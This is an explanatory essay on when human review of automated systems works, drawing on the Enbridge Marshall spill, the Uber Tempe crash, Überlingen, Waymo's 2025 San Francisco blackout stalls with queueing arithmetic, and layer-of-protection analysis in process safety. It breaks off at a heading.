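Their explanation was *column separation*. When the pressure in a pipeline drops too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the column of liquid. The software was designed for a pipe full of liquid, so Enbridge's analysts treated its alarms as invalid whenever there was a gap. The diagnosis was very hard to overturn because a leak would also set off alarms, and anyone who already believed there was a gap had a reason to ignore them.

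The analyst on the first shift attributed the alarm to column separation, the operator agreed, and nobody looked for the cause. When the next shift restarted the line at about 4 a.m., the alarms returned. Enbridge required staff to shut a line down if they couldn't explain a problem within ten minutes. It had adopted the rule after a 1991 spill in Minnesota, when its controllers pumped oil into a broken pipe for over an hour because they also suspected column separation. But the shift used an unapproved draft procedure that let them estimate how long the gap would take to fill and start the ten minutes after that, and they ran the line for about an hour.

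They noticed that the volumes didn't add up. The shift lead told the on-call supervisor that about 600 cubic metres had drained out of the line and that they had pumped in 1,600 without getting the pressure back. They had either packed the oil in somewhere, he said, or "put it on the ground". The supervisor saw two choices, to "either consider it a leak, or try it again". The analyst told him to call it a false alarm, and he approved another start. An operator at the receiving end suggested a leak, but his colleagues dismissed the idea.

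An electrician walked around the Marshall pumping station and found no oil, because the break was about 0.6 miles away. Later that morning a regional manager said he wasn't convinced there was a rupture, because someone would have smelled the oil and called. Residents had been calling the local emergency services about a smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but nobody had told Enbridge. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company employee called the control room to report oil in a creek.

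The staff's doubts about the alarms were partly reasonable. Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, said in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that 99 out of 100 such alarms are false. If so, staff were right to think that any single alarm was probably false, and a run of alarms added little evidence of a leak, because one column separation could have triggered them all. Staff should have given much more weight to the missing oil and the location. The line's three column separations in the previous year had all been further downstream, and Marshall had no appreciable change in elevation to cause one.

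### Which causes were present?

The control room's stored data showed that the pressure at Marshall had dropped to zero at the moment of the break, but the night shift looked back only as far as its own restart. An operator on the following shift thought the handover made no sense, checked the previous evening's data and found the drop. Lack of information was not the main problem. Enbridge staff who later simulated the leak also believed that the control room had had enough information, though they knew in advance where the simulated leak was.

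Confusion over authority is a better explanation. A supervisor told investigators that the operator had the final say on shutting down a line, but operators were not properly trained on the leak-detection screens and generally took the analyst's reading as conclusive. Under the analysts' flowchart, the operator decided whether to restart. One analyst said checking the pressures was the operator's job. The operator said he was too busy with three other pipelines and had expected the analyst and shift leads to check the pressures. Operators, analysts and shift leads could each have found the leak, but each group had reason to think the others were looking for it.

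On the first shift, a mentor was also supposed to observe the operator, who was requalifying after six months' leave. The mentor was busy with another project and did not observe. She told investigators she had "complete confidence" in the operator, who had 29 years of experience. Swain and Guttmann's work would predict this lapse in anyone who checks a trusted colleague.

A habit of bending procedures seems to have mattered more here than loss of skill through automation or pressure to meet an output target. An NTSB investigator quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) called it "a culture of deviance". It is hard to blame automation for any loss of skill. An employee quoted by Michigan Public (2012) said that experienced control room staff now tended to have only three or four years' experience, but he was complaining about turnover. There is also little sign of an output target, since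 the shift stopped the line twice.

The government's review had become nominal too. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) found that the federal pipeline regulator had inspected Enbridge's maintenance programme in 2003 and 2006. Both times, the regulator criticised how the company combined its inspection data, but it never checked whether Enbridge had fixed the problem. A 2005 inspection detected the crack that eventually broke the pipe, but Enbridge did not recognise it as a threat.

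### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green argues that nominal review can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies give officials a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. In his view, the oversight requirement creates a false sense of security and moves responsibility from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

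Suppose the distributor's board would refuse to buy software that spoils ten loads a week. If a salesman adds that a dispatcher will approve every decision, the board may buy it without asking how many of the ten losses she will prevent. On Green's view, her presence has then done harm, even if she prevents one or two.

How much harm the requirement does depends on what would have happened without it. If the board would have bought the software anyway, the dispatcher has not legitimised the purchase and may save some food. Green has much stronger evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly than about what officials would otherwise have done, which is difficult to observe. But his proposal that an organisation should have to show that its oversight works before relying on it is sensible either way.

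### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't prevent an error may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a reviewer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish argues that people tend to hold that operator responsible even when the operator had little control over what the system did.

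The usual example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB's 2019 report gives Elish a good deal of support. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and each time discarded its record of her earlier movements. It did not account for people crossing the road outside pedestrian crossings. When it detected the danger, it suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to avoid false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one.

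The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had more control in the final seconds before the crash than Elish's description of the operator suggests. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked down repeatedly during the trip, including for most of the last six seconds, though her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her inattention as the probable cause.

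In 2019, prosecutors decided that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the fatal 2018 crash of its self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona. The next year, prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But the NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors. Uber had cameras in the cars but rarely checked what drivers were doing.

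Vasquez could have prevented this crash, but Uber could have foreseen that a driver would eventually stop watching a car that nearly always drove itself. The courts held her responsible for her conduct that night but punished no one for Uber's decision to depend on one person's unbroken attention.

### What a named person is still good for

One could reply to Green and Elish that even a reviewer who catches few errors may discourage careless deployment, because her presence means that somebody has to answer for the system. She is also someone for everyone else to call when something goes wrong.

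Marshall gives some support for the second benefit. The control room missed the leak for 17 hours, but when the gas company employee rang, he reached someone who could close the valves. The residents who smelled oil the night before had called a local dispatch centre, which didn't pass their calls on. A driverless system without a staffed telephone line would have left the gas employee in the same position as the residents.

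Accountability also seems to make reviewers more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, again using their simulated flight task, found that students were less prone to automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. So it matters what people are accountable for, and a dispatcher who answers only for late deliveries has a strong reason to approve.

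The evidence for deterrence is much weaker. The Tempe case suggests that the law can punish a reviewer without reaching the managers who designed her job. If so, the threat deters the wrong person. Naming an executive who can refuse to deploy the system would be a more plausible deterrent than naming a dispatcher who can't. EDPS similarly argues that putting a person in the process should not be a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

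### Signs of nominal review

An outsider can often see that review has become nominal before an accident reveals it. None of these signs is conclusive, but several together should worry a manager:

- Approvals take about the same few seconds whether the case is simple or complicated.
- A rejection requires a form and a phone call, while an approval requires one click.
- Reviewers never contact anyone outside the room, and their rejections never cite a fact that was missing from the screen.
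- Managers usually reverse the rejections, or nobody can remember one.
- One explanation, such as column separation, closes case after case without anyone checking it.
- Reviewers and analysts each say that the other checks the underlying data.

A high approval rate, the sign of nominal review that people mention most, proves nothing by itself. Ten of the distributor's 1,000 weekly decisions are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. A reviewer who rejected ten decisions at random would also approve 99%, but would stop a wrong one only about once every ten weeks. The dispatcher in the earlier calculation catches seven errors but approves only 94%, because she also rejects about 50 sound plans, so her manager couldn't rank the three reviewers by approval rate.

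Changes in the approval rate are more useful than the rate itself. If a faulty update triples the software's errors and the reviewer still approves 99% of its decisions, she is missing most of the errors.

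## When are people too slow or too few to be the final check?

The staff in Enbridge's control room had 17 hours to notice a broken pipe, but when a tree falls against a high-voltage power line, the grid has about a tenth of a second to cut off the current. That is too little time for an engineer in the control room to read the alarm. The current through the tree can be many times what the line normally carries, and if it flows for more than a few tenths of a second, nearby generators may fall out of step with the rest of the grid and shut down.

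### Relays that act without approval

Grid companies use *protection relays* to disconnect faulty lines without human approval. These devices measure the current and voltage on a line and open a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. A short circuit makes the current rise and the voltage fall, so one common type of relay divides voltage by current. If the result is well below a set value, the fault is close and the relay trips the breaker at once. If the fault seems to be further away, the relay waits a few tenths of a second or longer so that a relay nearer the fault can act first.

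Engineers choose a relay's settings in advance, and operators decide afterwards what to do about a line that stays out of service. Like any preset limit, the settings can be wrong for a case that nobody foresaw. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a line that had no fault. Other lines had already failed, so this one was carrying a heavy current at a low voltage, which produced the same readings as a distant short circuit. American and Canadian investigators treated this disconnection as the point where the failures began to spread out of control, in a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people.

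Regulators made grid companies change the relay settings so that a heavy load alone would not trip a line. Requiring an engineer's approval before any relay could act would have been a poor remedy. An engineer with time to think might have recognised an overload, but she would always have been too late for a real short circuit.

### Überlingen: who prevails?

Some emergencies give a person time to act but not to settle a disagreement with a machine. Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. The Zurich controller responsible for both planes was covering two workstations alone while his colleague rested, and he noticed the danger less than 45 seconds before the collision. He told the Russian crew to descend.

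Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance equipment on the two aircraft, TCAS, told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The two TCAS units coordinate their advice without input from the ground, so that one aircraft goes up and the other goes down. The DHL crew obeyed. In the Russian cockpit, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS advice, repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

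The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian crew's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. Pilots in Japan had narrowly avoided a similar collision the year before. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

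Automation should not always override people. In 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Neither crew could recover, and 346 people died. TCAS deserves priority over a controller because it has fresher data and has already coordinated a maneuver with the other aircraft. The second reason would hold even if the controller usually had better judgment, since a crew that obeys him departs from a coordinated maneuver he can't see.

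Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own equipment and tried to phone Zurich, but they couldn't get through because Zurich's main telephone system was down for maintenance.

### The San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi at a dead traffic light has much more time. It can wait a few seconds for a person's answer if that person isn't busy with other cars.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The most detailed account of what Waymo's cars did is the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services (Waymo, 2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of the cars drove in the affected area at some point. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but some sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go and stayed where they were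 until somebody answered.

By Waymo's account, this caused no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose far above the usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and tried to park its cars or return them to the depot. It had begun recalling some of them at 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power.

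The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which they could not proceed without outside help, under the CPUC's definition. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself. In the other 63 or so, staff or first responders had to move it. Waymo points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that nobody can be sure the cars needed help every time without reviewing each stop. After a hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. SFCTA confused stops with cars, and its figure is nearly twice the number of Waymos in the area.

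In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments counted 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, since a car that can't move keeps blocking the road even when it isn't taking passengers. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven incidents, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

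A stopped Waymo also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a street that a fire crew needed. The agencies admit that they can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage, and that staff were too busy to record everything.

One of their cases doesn't fit Waymo's explanation. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., they had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. That was more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so a backlog at five o'clock can't have caused the obstruction.

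### A second queue

The city's dispatchers could bypass the cars' queue for assistants by calling Waymo's hotline for first responders, but the hotline was also short-staffed. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of which the city believes was spent on hold. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive himself and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately".

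An earlier emergency, in June 2025, had given Waymo some warning that this could happen. Dispatchers needed five calls and 38 minutes on the same hotline, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. As in Zurich, people outside the control room knew about the danger but couldn't reach anyone who could act on it.

### Why did the answers take so long?

Soon after the blackout, before Waymo gave its account, Smith suggested three possible causes. The cars might have lost their wireless connection. The cars' software might have rejected the assistants' advice. Or Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

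CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* favours the first explanation, reporting that the cars lost contact when the 5G network failed. Waymo's filing doesn't mention a network failure. Some cars may well have lost their connection, but a surge of requests reached the assistants, so many others must have kept theirs. At the hearing, Waymo said the system had simply been overwhelmed. This leaves Smith's third explanation open, and the arithmetic below gives a reason to take it seriously.

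A few days after the blackout, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. An extra check on a dark signal takes a few seconds when a few dozen cars share a team of assistants, but with hundreds of cars in the same blackout, those waiting for the check blocked junctions. Waymo hasn't said how often an assistant told a car not to cross. If assistants almost always told cars to go ahead, the check may have prevented very little harm even on ordinary days.

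### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic signals, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. It told the March hearing that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many assistants it had per car, or when it would have more capacity.

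Marking a region is probably the best of these changes, because one person can now confirm a power outage for hundreds of cars at once instead of handling what amounted to the same request from each. But it helps only with blackouts. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock when more than 100,000 people came into San Francisco for the fireworks. The mayor wrote to the state that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed" that night, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reported that several Waymos stalled on flooded streets in November.

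Neither of the state's regulators seems to have published a finding on what went wrong during the December blackout. In August, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the blackout. CPUC staff ruled the objection out of scope because road safety is a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but they asked Waymo to describe how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions.

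In April, the California DMV adopted rules that relate to the hotline and the blocked streets. The rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In November, the DMV also barred Waymo from California's freeways, though this was over incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

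### How many machines can one person serve?

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate when a team of people assisting robots will run out of time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its *neglect time*, how long it can work before it needs a person again. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used a similar quantity to work out the *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate at once.

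Let T be the time a machine runs unaided and s the time a person needs to deal with it. One full cycle takes T + s seconds, and the machine occupies the person for s of them. She can therefore fit in this many machines before one has to wait:

Fan-out = (T + s) / s = T/s + 1

Suppose every robotaxi in a blackout drives for 60 seconds between requests, and each answer takes 20 seconds. One assistant can then handle 60/20 + 1 = 4 cars (the fan-out), because three can drive while the assistant answers the fourth. Seventy assistants could serve 280 cars without a queue.

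This assumes that the requests arrive in perfect rotation, which they never do. In a standard queueing model where both times vary at random around these averages, each car waits about 21 seconds per request when one assistant handles four cars. With a pool of 70 assistants and 280 cars, the wait falls to about two seconds because an assistant is usually free. This is a good argument for a shared pool like Waymo's, as long as the cars don't all need help in the same minute.

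Fan-out also leaves out the time a person needs to understand the situation. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) simulated one operator in charge of several drones. A drone may wait while the operator solves its problem, while she deals with other drones, or because she has lost track of the situation and takes time to notice and understand what has changed. When they included these waits, the number of drones an operator could handle fell by up to 67%. The last kind of wait reduced capacity the most, and it caused a 36% reduction even in a highly automated system that called on the operator only for exceptions.

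The same reduction would cut the 280 cars to about 180. Robotaxi assistants may do somewhat better because software alerts them to each request, though they still have to make sense of a junction they have never seen.

### When the queue never clears

With more than 280 cars, every assistant is busy all the time and cars begin to wait. Call the number of cars N, the number of assistants c and the average wait W. Each car now goes through a cycle of driving, waiting and getting an answer, which lasts T + W + s seconds, so the fleet sends N/(T + W + s) requests per second. The assistants can answer c/s per second. When the queue has settled, these two rates are equal, which gives:

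W ≈ N·s/c − T − s

If 1,000 cars share 70 assistants, each answer takes 20 seconds, and each car drives for 60 seconds between requests, the wait for an assistant is 1,000 × 20/70 − 60 − 20, or about 206 seconds. Each car would drive for a minute and then stand still for about three and three-quarter minutes, including the 20 seconds for its answer.

The assistants release 3.5 cars per second however long the queue is, and each released car drives for 60 seconds. So about 210 cars are driving at any moment, 70 are getting an answer, and the other 720 are waiting. In a fleet of 280, 210 cars would also be driving, so each car the company adds beyond 280 in effect adds one more stationary car to the street.

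Changes to the assumptions don't all help equally:

| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 206 seconds |
| Cars run for 120 seconds between requests, not 60 | 146 seconds |
| Answers take 10 seconds, not 20 | 73 seconds |
| 140 assistants, not 70 | 63 seconds |
| 280 cars, not 1,000 | None, if requests are evenly spaced |

Software that halves the number of requests per mile helps least here. The cars spend most of their time in the queue, so driving longer between requests makes little difference to the queue. To serve all 1,000 cars without a queue, the company would need 250 assistants.

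Only the figure of 70 people comes from Waymo. The other inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works. Waymo gave that figure in early 2026, so it may not have been exact on the night of the blackout. Those 70 people also served every city where Waymo operated, so San Francisco would have had only some of them.

The real figures also suggest that the average workload was modest. If the cars had asked for confirmation at all 7,000 of the dark signals they crossed that day, and each answer had taken 20 seconds, 70 assistants could have answered them all in 33 minutes. So either the requests arrived very close together, the answers took much longer than 20 seconds, most of the assistants were busy elsewhere, or the requests were reaching the wrong people in the wrong order, as Smith suspected. Only Waymo has the data needed to determine which of these explanations is correct.

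The order in which assistants answer the cars matters because the cars can block each other, as Smith noticed. If an assistant tells the car at the back that it may cross, that car still can't move until someone has also answered the car in front, and by then the first answer may be out of date. The formula ignores this and would underestimate the delay.

### Alarm floods

Operators in industrial control rooms faced the same problem decades earlier. A large plant has thousands of sensors that can raise an alarm, and one failure may set off hundreds of them as its effects spread. Engineers call this an *alarm flood*.

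In July 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every two to three seconds. Much of the trouble came from a valve that was shut although the control system showed it as open. The operators had little chance of working this out while acknowledging alarms.

The industry has since published limits. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide from a British-based association of equipment users, describes an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable in normal running, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, an American standard, defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, compared with nearly 130 per operator in the same length of time at Milford Haven.

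By that standard, the assistants in the fan-out example would be in a flood even without a queue, because each would answer three requests a minute, or 30 in ten minutes. The limits don't apply directly, since deciding whether a junction is clear is easier than diagnosing a refinery. But nobody would expect a control-room operator to work at that pace for a whole evening and still notice the one request that was different. A company that staffs its assistants to the full fan-out is therefore planning for answers that are quick but not very careful.

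Plants reduce alarm floods by grouping alarms that have a common cause, or by suppressing alarms that inevitably follow from one the operator has already seen. Waymo's blackout regions reduce requests in much the same way. But when few alarms appear, an operator may not be able to tell whether the plant is running normally or the alarm system has failed. Before the 2003 blackout, the alarm software at the Ohio power company stopped working, and for over an hour operators there took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing new was wrong.

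### What can replace a person as the final check?

If people can't respond in time, an organisation has four main alternatives. Most well-designed systems use several of them together.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Most useful for | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering limit | Before or during the action | Known dangers that a measurement can describe | Conditions change and nobody revises the limit |
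| Independent monitor | Within milliseconds or seconds | Errors the main system doesn't recognise | It depends on the same faulty data |
| Safe fallback | When the system or its human help fails | Cases where waiting does little harm | Too many machines use it at once |
| Later audit | Hours to months afterwards | Patterns across many decisions | The first harm has already happened |

The food distributor from the earlier examples could build an *engineering limit* into its planning software that stops chilled loads from going to any cold store that hasn't reported a safe temperature in the past half-hour. This would serve the same purpose as the dispatcher's phone call to the northern warehouse, but it would apply to every reroute and take none of her time. It would also block some sound reroutes when a thermometer lost its connection. Relays have the same trade-off, because a more sensitive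 relay catches more faults but also cuts off more healthy lines.

An *independent monitor* watches the system and can stop it. TCAS is a good one because it doesn't use the controller's radar or depend on his attention. A second program that checked the distributor's reroutes against the same temperature records would be a poor one, just as a second reviewer adds little when she reads the same screen. The distributor would do better with a thermometer in each trailer and a rule that sends the load to the nearest working cold store if the food gets too warm. Someone also has to decide in advance whether the dispatcher can overrule that instruction. Otherwise a driver could receive contradictory orders, as the Russian crew did.

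*Safe fallbacks* are the alternative that robotaxi and truck companies rely on most. When the software can't handle a situation and no person responds, the vehicle stops. This is usually sensible for one car on one street, since other drivers can go round it. It becomes dangerous when the same problem affects the whole fleet. At seven metres each, the 720 waiting cars in the example would fill about five kilometres of traffic lane.

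On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, in central China, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, Fortune, 2026). The police suspected a system failure, and Caixin Global (2026) describes the stops as safety measures that the failure had triggered. There were minor collisions but no injuries. One passenger sat for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road with lorries passing on both sides, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. His calls through the car's emergency button kept getting cut off. China then suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

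Smith argues that a stop in a live traffic lane shouldn't count as a safe fallback. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle reaches when it can't continue, and he has pushed for years to set a minimum for how safe that state must be. He thinks a car that pauses in traffic where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, one that relies on a person to take over. This seems right for a ring road, but it would be too strict for a car that waits ten seconds at a junction, so the rule would need a time limit.

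The distributor's fallback of holding a trailer at the next rest area can fail when many trailers stop at once. If a storm closes the motorway and stops forty, a rest area with room for ten will overflow onto the slip road, and the food in all forty will start to warm. A company therefore has to test its fallback with the largest number of machines that one event could stop. It can also limit that number, as Zoox does by taking robotaxis out of service when too many of its assistants are busy. This keeps the fleet within its fan-out if demand for help rises gradually, but in a sudden blackout the cars are already on the road and need somewhere to go.

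Koopman and Cummings told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that regulators should set extra permit requirements for companies whose fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Cummings also wants backup remote staff for catastrophes. Backup staff would shorten the queue, and the formula can be used to estimate how many might be needed, but they could not help a car that had lost its connection. Koopman's proposal that companies prove they could cope with an earthquake is more demanding, because the network, the roads and the assistants' own building might all fail together.

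*Later audit* is enough by itself only when the first few errors do little harm, as with a surplus pallet of tinned tomatoes. Elsewhere it helps by correcting the other three, as when the 2003 investigation led to new relay settings. Auditors need detailed records to do this. San Francisco's agencies have asked for the number, duration and location of the December stops to plan for the next emergency. Waymo claims that most of this information is confidential, so the city has had to rely on the totals Waymo chose to release.

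## What makes a human check substantive?

The dispatcher who phones the northern warehouse saves the chilled load because she can stop the reroute, can find out about the broken cold store, is alert enough to think of calling, and cares more about saving the food than clearing her screen. If any of these were missing, the trailer would probably go north. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets these four requirements, which they call causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

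### Four conditions

*Causal power* means the overseer can change what happens. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that everyone ignores by default. *Epistemic access* means she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action against it, though she needn't know everything. *Self-control* means she can decide on an action and carry it out. She may lack it if she is exhausted or if her job is too dull for a normal person to concentrate on. *Fitting intentions* means she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

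A visitor could look for each of these in a workplace:

| Condition | In a dispatch office | In a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A rejected reroute stays rejected unless a manager gives a reason | The operator can shut down a pipeline without asking anyone |
| Epistemic access | The dispatcher has the warehouses' phone numbers and time to call them | The screen shows raw pressures beside the software's interpretation |
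| Self-control | She takes real breaks and can slow the flow of proposals | A colleague takes over when the operator is tired |
| Fitting intentions | Her bonus counts spoiled food as well as late deliveries | Nobody loses pay over a shutdown that proves unnecessary |

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. This helps with Elish's worry about moral crumple zones. If the distributor closes the regional office that used to tell the dispatcher about breakdowns, she may lack epistemic access, and then she isn't responsible for the spoiled food even though her name is on the approval.

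The definition is nearly true by construction, because someone who can prevent a harm, knows enough to do so, is able to act and wants to act will usually prevent it. Much depends on the word "enough", which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave vague because a person beside a factory robot needs different powers from one who reviews university applications. So a manager can't use the conditions to work out whether her reviewers catch 70% of errors or 20%.

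A reviewer can find out what a human check is missing by asking whether the same person has the authority to stop the system and the knowledge to decide when to stop it. In the Marshall oil spill, the operator had the authority to stop the pipeline, the analysts were trained to interpret the alarms, and local residents could smell the oil, but nobody had both the authority and the knowledge.

### When engineers count a person as protection

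Engineers who try to prevent explosions at chemical plants and fuel depots have a stricter test for human checks. In a *layer of protection analysis*, they list the safeguards between a fault and an accident, estimate how often each safeguard fails when needed, and multiply:

Accident frequency = fault frequency × chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails × …

Suppose a fuel tank's gauge sticks once every ten years, and when it does, the tank will overflow unless an operator responds to a separate alarm. If the alarm and operator together fail one time in ten, the tank will overflow about once a century. Engineers then credit the operator's response with a tenfold reduction in risk.

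Engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails one time in ten, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, engineers may be able to claim one in a hundred, but no better. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, allows an alarm with a human response to count for up to a tenfold reduction in risk. A company that claims more must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, the category that also covers automatic shutdowns.

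Companies haven't always followed this convention. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference presentation, reported that some gave operators no credit for reducing risk, while others credited them with reducing it up to a hundredfold. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asked whether companies do enough to ensure that operators actually achieve the assumed 90% success rate.

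The one-in-ten figure resembles Swain and Guttmann's estimate for a routine check with a checklist, but the two may not be independent. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) traces the human failure rates in a standard American book on the method partly to Swain's work on nuclear plants. It also warns that when two sources give identical values, one may have repeated the other.

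### What an operator must do to earn the credit

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. Regulators later asked British fuel companies to analyse their safeguards. Chambers and Pearson report that some companies counted a high-level alarm as a safeguard even though it relied on the same gauge whose failure would cause the overflow. Others described the sensor and the alarm without explaining who would respond or how that person would stop the fuel. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) summarises a complete safeguard as "detect – think – do".

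The alarm must therefore be independent of the fault. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) applies the same rule to people. If an operator's mistake started the problem, the analysis can't count on that operator to fix it, because the tiredness or bad instructions behind the mistake are probably still there.

The response must also be definite. For alarms that safety depends on, HSE cites industry guidance that the written response should be "simple, obvious and invariant". Enbridge's rule of shutting down after ten minutes was simple and obvious, but it was not invariant in practice because staff could postpone the start of the ten minutes.

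Bridges, a consultant, says an operator has sufficient time only if she needs no more than half the time between the alarm and the point at which harm becomes unavoidable. She should also have more than five minutes if she can deal with the problem from the control room, and more than ten if she has to go out into the plant. A robotaxi assistant who answers within seconds would earn no credit under these rules. That may be too harsh, since judging a junction is simpler than diagnosing a problem in a chemical plant, but it is a good reason for the car to have a safe fallback.

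Finally, the company must train operators in the response and keep records that an auditor can check. Bridges suggests this may mean drilling each operator on each alarm once a year, with an audit after the first year and every five years after that. After a year or two of drills, he would let a company rely on expert judgement instead, although he ranks that as the least robust way to validate a failure rate.

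HSE has refused to give credit for an operator's check on grounds that would disqualify many reviewers. Chambers lists as grounds that the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and that the operator has other demands on their time. The operator at Marshall was also running three other pipelines and would have failed on the second ground.

Double-counting is another common fault. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance published in 2009 after the explosion, lists it alongside over-optimistic human error rates. In one analysis that Chambers and Pearson reviewed, a second operator checked the first one's gauge reading by dipping the tank. The company assumed that each would err once in 1,000 times and multiplied the two rates to claim one failure in a million. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence gives about one failure in 2,000, even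 if the first operator's assumed error rate were right.

### Would the dispatcher qualify?

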